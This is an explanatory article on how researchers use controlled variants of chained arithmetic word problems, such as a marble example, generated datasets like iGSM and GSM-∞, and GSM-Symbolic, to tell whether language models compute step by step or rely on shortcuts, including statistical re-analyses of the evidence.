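# Reasoning or shortcuts: how language models solve chained counting problems, and how controlled variants tell the two apart

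## Chained counting problems and the two explanations of a right answer

A chained counting problem is a short arithmetic word problem that states some quantities outright, defines others in terms of them, and asks for one that a solver can reach only through several steps. Researchers use these problems to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The arithmetic is within reach of a schoolchild. What interests researchers is how a model arrives at its number, since several procedures can lead to the same right answer. A problem about marbles will serve as the example throughout:

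> Ann has 4 marbles. Ben has 3 more than Ann. Cal has twice as many as Ben. Dee has 5 fewer than Cal. How many marbles does Dee have?

Ben has 7 marbles, Cal has 14 and Dee has 9. A model that replies "9" may have worked out Ben's marbles, used them to get Cal's, and used those to get Dee's. Or it may have followed a cruder rule that happens to give the right answer on problems with this layout. The reply alone doesn't show which procedure the model used, so researchers alter the problem to make the two procedures give different answers, then check which one the model gives.

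### Hops, distractors and written steps

A dependency graph is a diagram of such a problem, with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to those that a solver computes from it. In the marble problem, the arrows form a single line from Ann to Ben to Cal to Dee. The arrows never form a loop, because a solver could not compute a quantity that depended on itself. A hop, or step, is one operation that turns known quantities into a new quantity needed for the answer. Ann's 4 is given, so it takes no hop, while the addition, the doubling and the subtraction are one hop each. The chain length is the number of hops on the shortest path from the given quantities to the answer, which is three here.

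*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of how models learn from easy and hard problems, calls this kind of problem linear because each step after the first uses the conclusion of an earlier step as a new premise. Step counts from different papers are not quite comparable. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic dataset called iGSM, whose difficulty score also counts stating a needed number as an operation. The marble problem has four operations by that score.

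Adding the sentence "Eve has 6 more than Ben" right after the sentence on Ben gives the graph a second arrow from Ben, which ends at Eve. No arrow leads from Eve towards Dee. Eve's marbles are a distractor, a stated quantity or relation that is not needed to find the answer. Distractor density is the share of a problem's statements that are distractors, in this case one in five. A wordier sentence about Eve would lengthen the text without changing the density. In the iGSM problem that Puduppully and colleagues use as an example, which asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh full of manatees, a remark about the walruses of a nearby estuary is a distractor.

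Models can write out steps before answering ("Ben has 4 + 3 = 7, so Cal has 14"), which researchers call a chain of thought, or give only the answer, such as "9". Written steps are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem, even though they show the intermediate quantities. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on iGSM problems with flawless written solutions, then gave them longer problems than any in training. On the hardest of these, 31.6% of the right answers came with written steps that did not validly lead to them. More than half of the faulty solutions had correct form and arithmetic, and went wrong only in which quantities a step used. Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid written solution does not show that no useful reasoning took place inside the model.

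### Two routes to 9

A solver who ignores the names could take the numbers in the order they appear and apply the operation next to each one. This solver would start with 4, add 3, double the total and subtract 5, which gives 9. The running totals of 7 and 14 match Ben's and Cal's marbles only because the sentences follow the order of the chain. The solver's rule doesn't link any total to a person.

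With Eve's sentence added, the rule predictably gives the wrong answer of 21, since 4 + 3 = 7, 7 + 6 = 13, 13 × 2 = 26, and 26 − 5 = 21. A solver who follows the dependency graph still gets 9, because Cal has twice as many as Ben no matter how many Eve has.

In stepwise computation, a model works out each intermediate quantity the answer needs and uses it in the next step. Its answer should therefore change when a needed quantity changes, and stay the same when only Eve's marbles change. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on common problems without computing the intermediate quantities, and fails when a surface pattern changes. If the shortcut is well specified, we can also test it by predicting which wrong answer will appear. The version with Eve is a controlled variant, which means it differs from the original in one chosen property and its correct answer is known.

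"Reasoning" here means only stepwise computation, which leaves open whether a model understands anything about marbles. This is close to the everyday sense in Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, which describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically from one another.

An answer of 21 is much better evidence for the shortcut than another wrong number would be, but it is not proof. A hurried person could read "twice as many as Ben" as "twice as many as Eve", because Eve was the last name mentioned. Eve has 13, twice that is 26, and Dee again ends up with 21. This person computes step by step but uses the wrong name. Moving Eve's sentence to the end, just before the question, separates the two cases. The every-number rule then gives 9 + 6 = 15, while the hurried reader should get 9, because Eve's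 sentence no longer comes before Cal's. Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem. Irrelevant clauses lower accuracy in several published tests, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, found that the drop nearly vanished once clauses that a sensible reader might count as relevant were removed.

The hurried reader is an example of a third possibility, in which the solver follows the right procedure but carries it out unreliably. A solver who gets each hop right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will miss about one three-hop problem in seven without using any shortcut. These errors should scatter over many wrong numbers, appear on the original problem as well as the variant, and become more common as the chain grows. A shortcut should cause almost no errors on the original problem but repeatedly produce the same wrong number on the variant.

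Real failures are not always easy to assign to one explanation or the other. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised problems from fifteen popular test sets to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems after the clean-up, so bad answer keys could not account for every error. Models also failed consistently on certain kinds of problem. Because unreliable execution can produce consistent errors too, a consistent error is evidence of a shortcut only if it is the error that the shortcut predicts.

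### Four shortcuts and what should break them

Four shortcuts come up repeatedly in work on word problems. All of them give 9 on the original marble problem.

| Shortcut | What the solver does | Change that should break it | Stepwise answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled template | Recognises a familiar problem and reuses its recipe (add, double, subtract) | "Dee has 5 times as many as Cal" in place of "5 fewer than Cal" | 70 | 9 |
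| Every number in order | Applies each number as it comes, whoever it belongs to | "Eve has 6 more than Ben" after the sentence on Ben | 9 | 21 |
| Keyword to operation | Takes "more" as plus and "fewer" as minus | "Cal has 5 fewer than Dee" in place of "Dee has 5 fewer than Cal" | 19 | 9 |
| Chaining numbers without intermediate values | Joins the numbers into one running expression and never settles what Cal has | "Dee has 20 minus however many Cal has" as the last statement | 6 | −6, if the solver tacks "minus 20" onto the end |

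One variant is rarely enough to show how a model reached its answer. A change that breaks one shortcut can leave another intact. When Dee has 5 times as many as Cal, a solver that uses every number in order still gets 70, the same answer as a careful reasoner. Swapping Cal and Dee in the "fewer" sentence makes both the keyword rule and the every-number rule fail, so a reply of 9 could come from either.

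*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) provides direct evidence of recalled templates, using puzzles from cognitive psychology. In one puzzle, people work together, and their output depends on how many of them there are. In the altered version, they walk together, so the number of people no longer matters. Human participants found the altered puzzles easier, but the models did markedly worse. In 52.8% of their errors, the models still used the number of people in the calculation, as the original puzzle would have required. A recalled template would produce this error by carrying over the method from a problem with nearly the same words, but the remaining errors need another explanation.

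The keyword rule is older than language models, and people use it too. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems hard for students, calls it the direct translation strategy, in which a student looks for "more" or "less" and adds or subtracts accordingly. Stronger students tend to picture the situation first. In one of the review's examples, a bottle of olive oil costs 7 at the grocery store, 2 more than at the supermarket. The supermarket price is 5, but a student who follows the keyword adds 2 and gets 9. Early computer solvers made the same kind of mistake because of their data. According to *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2017), the verb "give" appeared only with subtraction in the standard datasets, in both training and test problems. The solvers got every "give" question right, then failed on a problem in which giving led to addition.

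Chaining numbers needs a little more explanation because a solver that does it may well leave Eve out. The method can fail when the order of a subtraction changes. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found models chaining numbers in direct answers. It gives the example of a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, which a model can flatten into 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 without computing a or b. If the middle statement is b = 3 − a instead, flattening fails because the solver must compute a before subtracting it.

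### Where the question came from

The current concern about shortcuts in word problems dates from 2021, when language models were far weaker than they are now. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) examined three neural networks that read a short problem and produce an equation. The best solved 88.7% of the problems in one standard collection, MAWPS, and 82.2% in another, ASDiv-A. Many researchers considered problems at this level solved and had moved on to harder ones.

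Patel and colleagues then deleted the question from every test problem, leaving only the story. The networks, trained on complete problems, still scored up to 77.7% on MAWPS and 64.4% on ASDiv-A. Always guessing the most common form of equation would have scored 17.7% and 21.2%, respectively.

Someone who saw the marble problem without its last sentence would probably guess that it asked about Dee, the last person mentioned, and would be right. High scores without the question therefore show mainly that the questions could be guessed from the stories. They do not show that the networks ignored the question when they had it. Patel and colleagues partly checked this by dividing the problems into those each network had solved without the question and those it had not. With the question restored, the best network solved about 93% of the first group, and it also solved 71.0% of the second group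 in MAWPS and 63.3% in ASDiv-A. It was therefore using some information from the question, although much of its overall score still came from problems that hardly needed one.

They also built a network that received each problem as an unordered bag of words. It scored 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A. Its choice of equation often depended on a single word. When a problem said that John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, the network relied on the word "every", multiplied, and correctly got 24 letters. When the problem said that he delivered 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, and asked for the number of houses, the network relied on "every" again and answered 72. Patel and colleagues argued that doing well on the tests proved little, since a network this crude could do it. They did not claim that other networks worked this way.

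To address this, Patel and colleagues wrote SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems, by varying 100 problems from ASDiv-A. Some variations change the question but keep the story, some change the facts so that a different operation is right, and some add an irrelevant number or reorder the sentences. The best network solved 43.8% of the problems. The network without word order solved 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% from always guessing the most common equation. The best network solved 78.3% of problems with two numbers in the text but 25.4% of those with three, which Patel and colleagues attributed to an inability to connect numbers with their context. No SVAMP problem needs more than two operations, so the results provide little evidence about long chains.

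Chained problems came with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school math problems that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced later the same year. Human writers composed the problems, which take two to eight steps each, and the team avoided problems that shared a template. A bright middle school pupil should be able to solve all of them. When OpenAI announced its dataset, the company's best system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

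Two observations in the 2021 GSM8K paper anticipate much of the later research. First, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% after training to give the answer directly. Second, some solutions reach the correct number through flawed reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues had their models produce 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick out good ones. They labelled a solution as good if its final number was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed. This was a nuisance in the training data, but it also illustrates the difficulty of judging a procedure by its result.

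GSM8K's problems are fixed and public, so a later model may have seen them, or similar ones, in training. Tian Ye and colleagues built iGSM partly for this reason. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), they trained models from scratch on its machine-made problems to rule out contamination and memorised templates, and concluded that the models had learned to generalise. Puduppully and colleagues chose iGSM two years later because it had supported such a favourable conclusion.

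### Why it is still a question

Current models rarely fail a plain problem like the one about the marbles. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5, and found near-perfect results on problems that require only operations on the given numbers. On a selection of problems from PISA, the international school assessment, o3 answered every one correctly, while 15-year-olds averaged 41%. Models now also solve open problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous one, the unit distance problem, in May 2026.

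Marble problems are therefore useful for finding out which procedure a given model uses under given conditions, but not for deciding whether any model can reason. The conditions include whether the model may write steps, how long the chain is and how many distractors surround it, and the same model may well behave differently as these change. Near-perfect scores on ordinary problems do not show which procedure a model used, because stepwise computation and a good shortcut give the same answers there.

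Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about how they do it. This is reasonable where a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof. But most uses of a model have no such check. The procedure matters in those cases because a shortcut that has worked a thousand times will fail on the first problem that breaks its pattern. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, argued in the same essay that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

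A more basic objection comes from a researcher quoted in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, who considers it impossible, in general, to tell whether a system solves a reasoning problem by reasoning or from memory. The general claim is hard to dispute, since a table of memorised answers could fit any finite list of problems. Controlled variants have a narrower aim, which is to test a particular prediction of one named shortcut at a time. If a model answers 70, 9, 19 and 6 to the four variants in the table, and does as well with fresh names and numbers, those four shortcuts can explain very little of its success.

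The two procedures may not be so cleanly separate. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of Puduppully's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that he places today's reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They place a model on it according to how much of the earlier text it needs to choose the next word. A model at the step-by-step end can use a last line such as "Cal has 14" to go on to Dee without looking back at Ann or Ben. To test the idea, they trained a small model to solve equations and varied how often the training solutions restated the current equation. Models that learned to restate it often were more accurate, and their intermediate steps were more often correct. But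 a mistake in a restated equation was also more likely to throw them off, and they tended to carry it through the rest of the solution.

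## How controlled problems are generated

Researchers can easily alter one marble problem by hand, but comparing chain lengths takes hundreds of problems at each length, and existing collections don't contain that many. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most test problems in GSM8K need three or four operations and only 26 need exactly eight. Researchers therefore write generators, programs that draw a dependency graph at random and then describe it in words. Because the program starts from the graph, it already has the right answer and a list of the quantities needed to find it.

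### From a hierarchy to a word problem

Tian Ye and colleagues described the iGSM generator in full in *Physics of Language Models*. The salt marsh problem from Puduppully and colleagues is a small example of its output. In plainer English than the original, it reads:

> Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each estuary has 2 walruses. A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

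(An ileum is a part of the small intestine, and a real manatee has one.) The generator builds such a problem in six steps.

1. It picks one of four ready-made hierarchies. The one used here runs from ecosystems through creatures and organs to cells, with about 100 names on each level, and this problem takes up the top three levels.
2. It draws a few items for each level and links items on neighbouring levels. The result is a structure graph, a diagram of what contains what. A link between "salt marsh" and "manatee" creates a quantity, the number of manatees in each salt marsh.
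3. It draws the dependency graph. The program settles which quantity the question will ask for and works backwards, adding arrows until every quantity in this part of the graph contributes to the answer. If it reaches a dead end, it starts again. The leftover quantities, such as the estuary's walruses, then join the graph as distractors.
4. It writes one sentence for each linked quantity, following a fixed pattern, and shuffles the sentences.
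5. It adds the question, either after the sentences or before them.
6. It writes the solution, with one line for each needed quantity, in an order that lets every line use only earlier results. Distractors get no line, so the solution is as short as possible.

Here, a salt marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 21 + 18 = 39 organs. The marsh then has 21 × 39 = 819 organs, which becomes 14 in iGSM's special arithmetic, described below.

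The solution involves all three kinds of dependency that Ye's team wanted to capture. A direct dependency is stated in a sentence, such as 3 more manatees than ilea. An instance dependency combines a number per group with a number of groups, so 21 manatees with 39 organs each have 819 organs in total. An implicit dependency comes from the meaning of the words. No sentence gives a manatee's total organs, so the solver has to know that ilea and salivary glands are organs and add them up. A model that learns only from iGSM must learn such facts from many problems, since each problem mentions just a few of the names.

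These features already make some of the crude rules from the marble table fail. Because the sentences are in random order, a solver that uses the numbers in the order they appear will rarely follow the chain. A solver that looks for keywords finds none for adding up the organs or for the final multiplication.

iGSM controls difficulty with two settings, the number of operations in the shortest solution and the number of quantities stated in the problem. The medium version allows up to 20 stated quantities. Its training problems take up to 15 operations, and its longer, out-of-distribution test problems take 20 to 23. The hard version allows up to 28 stated quantities, with up to 21 operations in training and up to 32 in the out-of-distribution tests.

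The operation count measures total work, not chain length. The salt marsh problem has five operations, and each one after the first depends on the one before. A problem that states three numbers and asks for their sum also has five operations (three for the stated numbers and two for the additions) but almost no chain.

The limit on stated quantities also means that the more quantities the answer needs, the less room remains for distractors. Puduppully and colleagues found an average of 2.66 unneeded quantities in medium problems with 15 operations, but only 1.35 in those with 23 operations, 60% of which had none. Tests on longer iGSM problems therefore include fewer distractors, which makes it harder to detect a model that simply computes everything.

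### What the safeguards rule out

A wrong answer to a long problem could come from an arithmetic mistake rather than from losing track of the chain of steps. To prevent this, iGSM works modulo 23, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 22, like the hours on a clock after 12. In the salt marsh, 39 organs become 39 − 23 = 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14, the remainder after dividing by 23. Quantities stay small however long the chain is, and each step in the written solutions has only one operation. There are 529 ordered pairs of numbers to add or multiply, few enough for even a small model to memorize.

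A model might also have memorised solution templates. A solution template is the pattern of steps left after removing the names and numbers from a solution. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that there are at least 7 billion templates for medium problems, which have 15 operations, and at least 90 trillion for hard problems, which have 21. The estimate uses the birthday paradox, in which a shared birthday becomes likely once a randomly chosen group is roughly as large as the square root of the number of days in a year. Similarly, if a large random sample of problems contains no repeated template, the total number of templates is probably at least around the square of the sample size.

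The main model in the study has about 100 million parameters, far too few to store a separate solution method for each of 90 trillion templates, so memorizing them all cannot explain its success. It could still have learned a shortcut simpler than any template, if one crude rule works on all of them.

iGSM also keeps the test templates out of training. The program computes a hash of each template, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. It divides the hash by 23 and sends the template to training if the remainder is below 17, and to testing otherwise. About a quarter of templates therefore never appear in training, and a model cannot pass the test by having seen the same problem with different numbers. But both sets come from the same program, so a shortcut that works on one will usually work on the other. Tests on longer chains add something here, because no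 training problem had that length. The split also works only for models that researchers train themselves. With a commercial model, they can generate fresh problems but cannot control what it has already read.

### Noise that a search tool cannot remove

Zhou and colleagues wanted to test existing models on problems of any length. They borrowed iGSM's graphs, dropped the modulus, rewrote the sentences and devised a way to add unlimited distractors without changing the answer. They allow arrows to run from needed quantities to unneeded ones but never the other way.

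Eve's sentence in the marble problem follows this rule. If Cal had twice as many marbles as Eve, an arrow would run from Eve back into the chain, and the answer would change. The program can add any number of people like Eve without changing the answer, as long as every new arrow points away from the chain. One sample problem from Zhou and colleagues asks for the total number of adult animals on Bundle Ranch. Two of its four statements are distractors about Hamilton Farm, and one of these defines the number of eagles on the farm in terms of the total that the question asks for.

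iGSM's arrows obey the same rule, but about half of its added distractors depend only on random numbers or on other distractors. In *GSM-∞*, most of the new arrows start at needed quantities, so that the distractors mention the same things as the statements that matter.

To see whether this made a difference, Zhou and colleagues used a retriever, a program that selects the pieces of a text most similar to a question. They first tried it on a task from RULER, an earlier test of long inputs, which hides a chain of variable assignments in unrelated filler, for a total of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% with the full text, 82.4% with only the 2,000 or so tokens the retriever had selected, and 98.4% when it could send the retriever further queries. On *GSM-∞* problems of the same length, the retriever failed to separate needed statements from distractors,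 and both retriever set-ups scored far lower than the model with the full text.

The team also varied the noise by padding problems with either stock sentences such as "The sky is blue" or documentary-style commentary written by GPT-4o. Using a retriever to choose the model's text, instead of giving it everything, improved performance with either kind of filler but not with distractors from the graph.

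Ordinary filler therefore tests little more than whether a model can ignore off-topic text, which it can do without understanding the chain. The graph-based distractors prevent this shortcut, but the check covers only filtering by similarity, and other clues may remain. Zhou and colleagues ensured that the needed quantities were positive and had fewer than four digits, but they did not check the distractors. Some distractors had irregular values, which the team noticed could confuse the models. Such values might cause errors even when a model reasons carefully, but they might also help it identify which statements to skip without reasoning through the chain.

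*GSM-∞* also includes "reverse" problems. In iGSM, the details always come before the totals, so any unstated operation is an addition or a multiplication. To add unstated subtraction and division, the program builds a problem as usual, works out every value, then hides a starting value and asks for it. A reverse marble problem would say that Dee has 9 marbles and ask how many Ann has. The solver must undo each step: 9 + 5 = 14, 14 ÷ 2 = 7, and 7 − 3 = 4. The keyword rule now fails at every step, because "fewer" calls for addition and "more" for subtraction.

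If the hidden value ends up multiplied by itself, the problem can have two valid solutions, so the program discards it. Most models did worse on reverse problems than on forward ones. A careful person might too, because reverse problems require working backwards or setting up an equation, so the difference alone is not a sign of shortcuts.

### Loopholes in the generator

Every generator has regularities its designers did not intend, and a model can learn these instead of the task. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, had to remove two of them, one after the other, from a kinship task for small models. The model reads a shuffled list of sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", some of them irrelevant, followed by a claim about how two people are related, and judges whether the claim is correct. A step up a generation counts as +1 and a step down as −1, and the sum determines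 the relation, with 0 for a sibling and 2 for a grandparent.

If every chain runs only upwards or only downwards, the size of the sum equals the number of steps. A model could then count relation words without working out who is related to whom. Chen therefore made the chains go up and then down, but this left a subtler clue. If a chain has K steps and u of them go up, the sum is u − (K − u) = 2u − K. Since 2u is even, the sum is even exactly when K is even. After a chain of four steps, a model could reject the claim "parent", which has the odd value 1, without tracing the chain.

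The remedy was to add hard negatives, which are false claims that a model cannot rule out by checking whether the sum is odd or even. When the right relation is "sibling", for example, the false claim might be "grandparent". Their values, 0 and 2, are both even, so the model needs the actual sum to choose between them. Chen found both loopholes by analysing the task rather than by observing a model using them. It is uncertain how much a model would have gained from them, especially as the irrelevant sentences make the steps harder to count.

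iGSM has a loophole of its own, which Puduppully and colleagues pointed out. Every training question asks for the quantity at the end of the needed chain. A model that always computes to the end of the chain would look as if it had worked out what the question required. In the marble problem, this would be the habit of answering with Dee's marbles whatever the question. Asking about Cal would expose the habit, and the original iGSM study did include a test with re-asked questions of this kind. When Puduppully and colleagues ran such a test, their model more often computed quantities that only the original question had needed.

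### How much a guess can earn

A score is hard to interpret without a guessing floor, the score a solver could get without reading the problem. This floor depends on how common each answer is. *Physics of Language Models* tests GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, two leading models of early 2024, on iGSM problems with arithmetic modulo 5, so the answer is always a number from 0 to 4. A solver that answered 0 every time would have scored about 32%, compared with 20% if the five answers were equally common.

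Multiplication explains the surplus, because a product is 0 whenever either factor is 0. Suppose two numbers are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and arithmetic is modulo 5. Both are nonzero with probability 4/5 × 4/5 = 64%, so their product is 0 in the other 36% of cases. Their sum is 0 in only 20%. iGSM problems mix the two operations, and the floor lies between 20% and 36%.

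A larger modulus lowers the score expected from random guessing but does not make all answers equally common. Modulo 23, a random guess is right 4.3% of the time, yet Puduppully and colleagues calculated that always answering 0 scores about 15%, because any value multiplied by a 0 in the chain becomes 0. A model that scored 17% on these problems would do about four times as well as random guessing but barely better than always answering 0, so its score would be little evidence that it could solve them. Zeros can also hide mistakes. Of the 750 correct answers with invalid written steps on the study's hardest problems, 119 were right only because a later multiplication by zero removed the effect of a wrong value.

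The modulo 5 test used only 30 problems for each operation count, so a solver that always answers 0 could easily score anywhere from 15% to 50% by luck. GPT-4o scored close to guessing level from 11 operations on, and GPT-4 Turbo from nine, but the exact point at which each model fell to that level is uncertain.

### What templates cost in naturalness

Generated problems read badly. In its original wording, the salt marsh problem includes the sentence "The number of each Salt Marsh's Manatee equals 3 more than each Manatee's Ileum." Ye's team chose not to worry about grammar, such as singular and plural. The meaning can also be strange. In the kinship task, two steps up and two steps down add up to 0, which makes the two people siblings, though most of us would call them cousins. In a review of the iGSM study, *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024)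 called the study's training and test sets "extremely unnatural in several respects" and criticised the large claims based on them.

How much this oddity matters depends on the model. If a model was trained only on iGSM, these sentences are ordinary language in its training data, so their oddity cannot explain its errors. But findings from such a model may not carry over to models trained on normal text.

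An existing model has the opposite problem, because unfamiliar wording can itself cause mistakes. In *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025), researchers took standard word problems that models had got wrong and rephrased them in more familiar sentence structures. This corrected some of the answers and raised accuracy by up to 15.5%. Part of the gain may be luck, since the models got a second try only at the questions they had failed.

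Test designers can reduce the problem. For the GPT-4 test, Ye's team used only a few names, described the hierarchy in an introductory paragraph and supplied five solved examples. Zhou and colleagues replaced phrases such as "South Zoo's Penguin" with "Penguin in South Zoo", because possessives could mislead the models, and avoided real place names to keep outside knowledge from interfering. They also told the models to assume that animals the problem did not mention did not exist, because otherwise a question about the total number of animals would have no definite answer. They list the lack of variety in the language as a limitation, but accepted it because a program with fixed templates can produce any number of problems without a language model.

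One useful control is to give the same model short problems in the same wording. If the model fails those too, the long problems are a poor test of how it handles chains. If it fails only on the longer ones, it can evidently read the sentences, though wording could still play a part, because even a small chance of misreading each sentence adds up over a long problem.

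## Changing names and numbers while the chain stays the same

If the people in the marble problem are renamed Priya, Omar, Rosa and Sam, and the marbles become stamps, the answer is still 9. The numbers can also change while the dependency graph stays the same. If Priya has 6 stamps, Omar has 2 more than Priya, Rosa has three times as many as Omar, and Sam has 4 fewer than Rosa, then Sam has 20. A solver that works out each quantity in turn should do equally well on every version, unless the new numbers make the arithmetic harder.

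A model that has memorised the original problem should do worse on the changed versions, but how much worse depends on what it memorised. If it learned only the answer, 9, it may still be right when the names change, but it should fail when new numbers change the answer to 20, because it will still reply 9. If it learned a recipe for solving the problem and recognises the problem by its names or amounts, changing either could stop it from finding the recipe.

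The main reason to suspect memorisation is benchmark contamination, where test problems or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. GSM8K is especially exposed because it is public.

### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), from a team at Apple, is the best-known test of this kind. The team turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, giving each variable a range, and adding conditions, for example that a division must give a whole number. Automated checks confirmed that the original values met the conditions and led to the original answer. The team also read ten samples from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved.

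Each template produced 50 variants, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions. The team tested 25 models. Most were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four were from OpenAI. The team gave the models eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

Scores varied from set to set, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% across the sets of variants. GPT-4o scored nearly the same on both, at 95% and 94.9%.

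When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, average scores stayed close to those on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered the averages and widened the spread of scores, and changing both had a larger effect. The team suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores, and more broadly that models match problems to similar ones from training instead of reasoning formally. The pattern fits memorisation, since a memorised answer would still be correct with new names but not with new numbers, but harder arithmetic would produce it too.

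The team also removed a clause from the templates, or added one or two. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. The first extra clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the answer becomes $24. The second takes 25% off any bill over $10, which makes it $18. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds irrelevant clauses instead.

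| Model | One clause fewer | Standard | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that accuracy tended to fall faster with each added clause and took this as a further sign of pattern matching. But an extra clause changes the chain, so a careful but fallible reasoner would lose accuracy too. If every clause carried the same risk of a mistake, each would remove the same fraction of right answers. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this well: it lost 12% of its right answers with the first added clause and 11% of the rest with the second. Phi-3.5-mini lost 21% and then 31%, but the clauses may not be equally hard, since some, like the discount on the phone bill, require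 both a comparison and a multiplication.

Arithmetic errors cannot explain the whole decline. On the problems with two extra clauses, 97.1% of the equations that Google's Gemma2-9b-it wrote were correct, yet it solved only 41.8% of the problems. Its main difficulty must have been choosing which equations to write. After further training on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, Phi-3.5 did slightly better on new problems of that kind but worse on those with two.

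### How much variation luck predicts

The variation between sets is less surprising than it looks, according to *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a re-analysis by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov on ICLR Blogposts. A model that solves each question with a fixed probability will score differently on different sets of 100 questions, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. If that probability is p, the standard deviation of the score (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is √(100 × p × (1 − p)) questions.

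For Phi-3.5-mini, p is 0.821 and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. The best and worst of fifty such scores would typically be about 17 points apart, slightly more than the experiment's gap of about 15. The real spread is probably smaller because all fifty sets share the same templates, and a template that a model always or never solves adds no variation. The formula also explains why scores spread out as clauses are added, since p × (1 − p) grows as p falls from near 1 towards one half.

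The score on the original questions is also uncertain. If a model solves 90 out of 100 problems, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 84% to 96%. The re-analysis uses the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for scores near 100% and runs from 82.6% to 94.5% here.

Even if we knew the model's exact accuracy on the variants, it would have to be more than seven points below 90% for us to rule out luck with the usual confidence. With only 100 variants, unrelated to the originals, the gap would have to be about ten points. We would still miss a real drop of that size about half the time.

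Comparing each variant with its own original makes the test more sensitive. If six problems go from right to wrong and none go the other way, luck would produce a result this one-sided once in 32 times, so a drop of six points can be convincing. More variants of the same templates also help, but 50 versions of one problem do not count as 50 independent problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* allows for this by calculating its margins of error from the 100 templates instead of the 1,000 questions it used.

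The ICLR Blogposts re-analysis had only total scores. It compared each model's results separately and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no clear difference. Two of the four significant results look doubtful, because the original study's table gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b each exactly the same average on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, which may be a copying error. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 instead of gaining 13.6.

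Taken together, the models seem to score slightly lower on the variants than on the originals, but the evidence is weak. The re-analysis picked two groups of seven models, to avoid counting closely related models as separate evidence, and compared each group's scores on originals and variants. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large by luck alone, were 0.047 and 0.078.

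In a later version of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the comparison with a coin. They argued that a person should get either every renamed version of a grade-school question right or every version wrong, depending on whether they understand it. Gemma2-9b failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved in their original form. The numbers were the same, so harder arithmetic could not be the reason.

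This is a fair point, since the formula predicts how much a score will vary if a model sometimes fails, but doesn't explain why a new name should make it fail. Still, a solver that occasionally slips would behave the same way. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people slip too, but think this is very rare on such easy problems.

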